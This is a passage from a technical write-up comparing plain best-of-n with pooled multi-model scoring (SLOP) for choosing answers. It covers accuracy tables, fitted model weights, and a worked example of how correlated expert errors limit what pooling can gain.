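| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

SLOP improved on best-of-n by up to 3.4 points when a weaker model supplied the candidates, and made no clear difference when the strongest model did. Accuracy also tended to rise more steadily with n. The fitted weights explain much of the gain. For Gemma's answers, Phi-3.5-mini had a weight of 33.9 and Gemma itself about 0, so Phi largely determined which answer was selected. A single answer from Phi gives 81.5% accuracy, which is better than using Phi to help select among 200 answers from any of the other models.

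The theory does not rule out a decline in true reward. Wang and colleagues extend the convergence result for soft best-of-n to the pooled distribution, but the limiting distribution can still be worse than a small pool if the weights are wrong. Returning the top candidate is best-of-n with a new proxy, so true reward can decline in the same way. The evidence against a decline is the steadier improvement in these tests, which stop at n = 200.

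#### Why correlated errors limit the pool

Wang and colleagues illustrate the limit with yes-or-no questions. Each of m experts gives evidence for the correct answer that averages 1 and varies normally from question to question with variance σ². Any two experts' evidence has correlation η. With the best weights, the pool is right with probability

Φ(√(m / [σ²(1 + η(m − 1))])),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 2, this gives the following accuracies.

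| Experts | η = 0 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 74% |
| 16 | 98% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 76% |

Independent experts eventually correct each other's mistakes. But with a correlation of 0.5, the first four experts add 5 points and all later ones together add about 2. In that case, adding one expert with different weaknesses helps more than adding many similar ones.

When experts differ in quality, fitted weights can subtract a weaker expert's score to cancel an error it shares with a better one. For Qwen2's answers, for example, Gemma's fitted weight was −9.4. But such weights are hard to estimate when experts are nearly duplicates. Wang and colleagues also calculated weights directly from the means and correlations of the experts' scores. For Gemma's answers, where the correlation estimates were close to degenerate, this gave an accuracy of 43.4%, slightly below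 choosing one answer at random.
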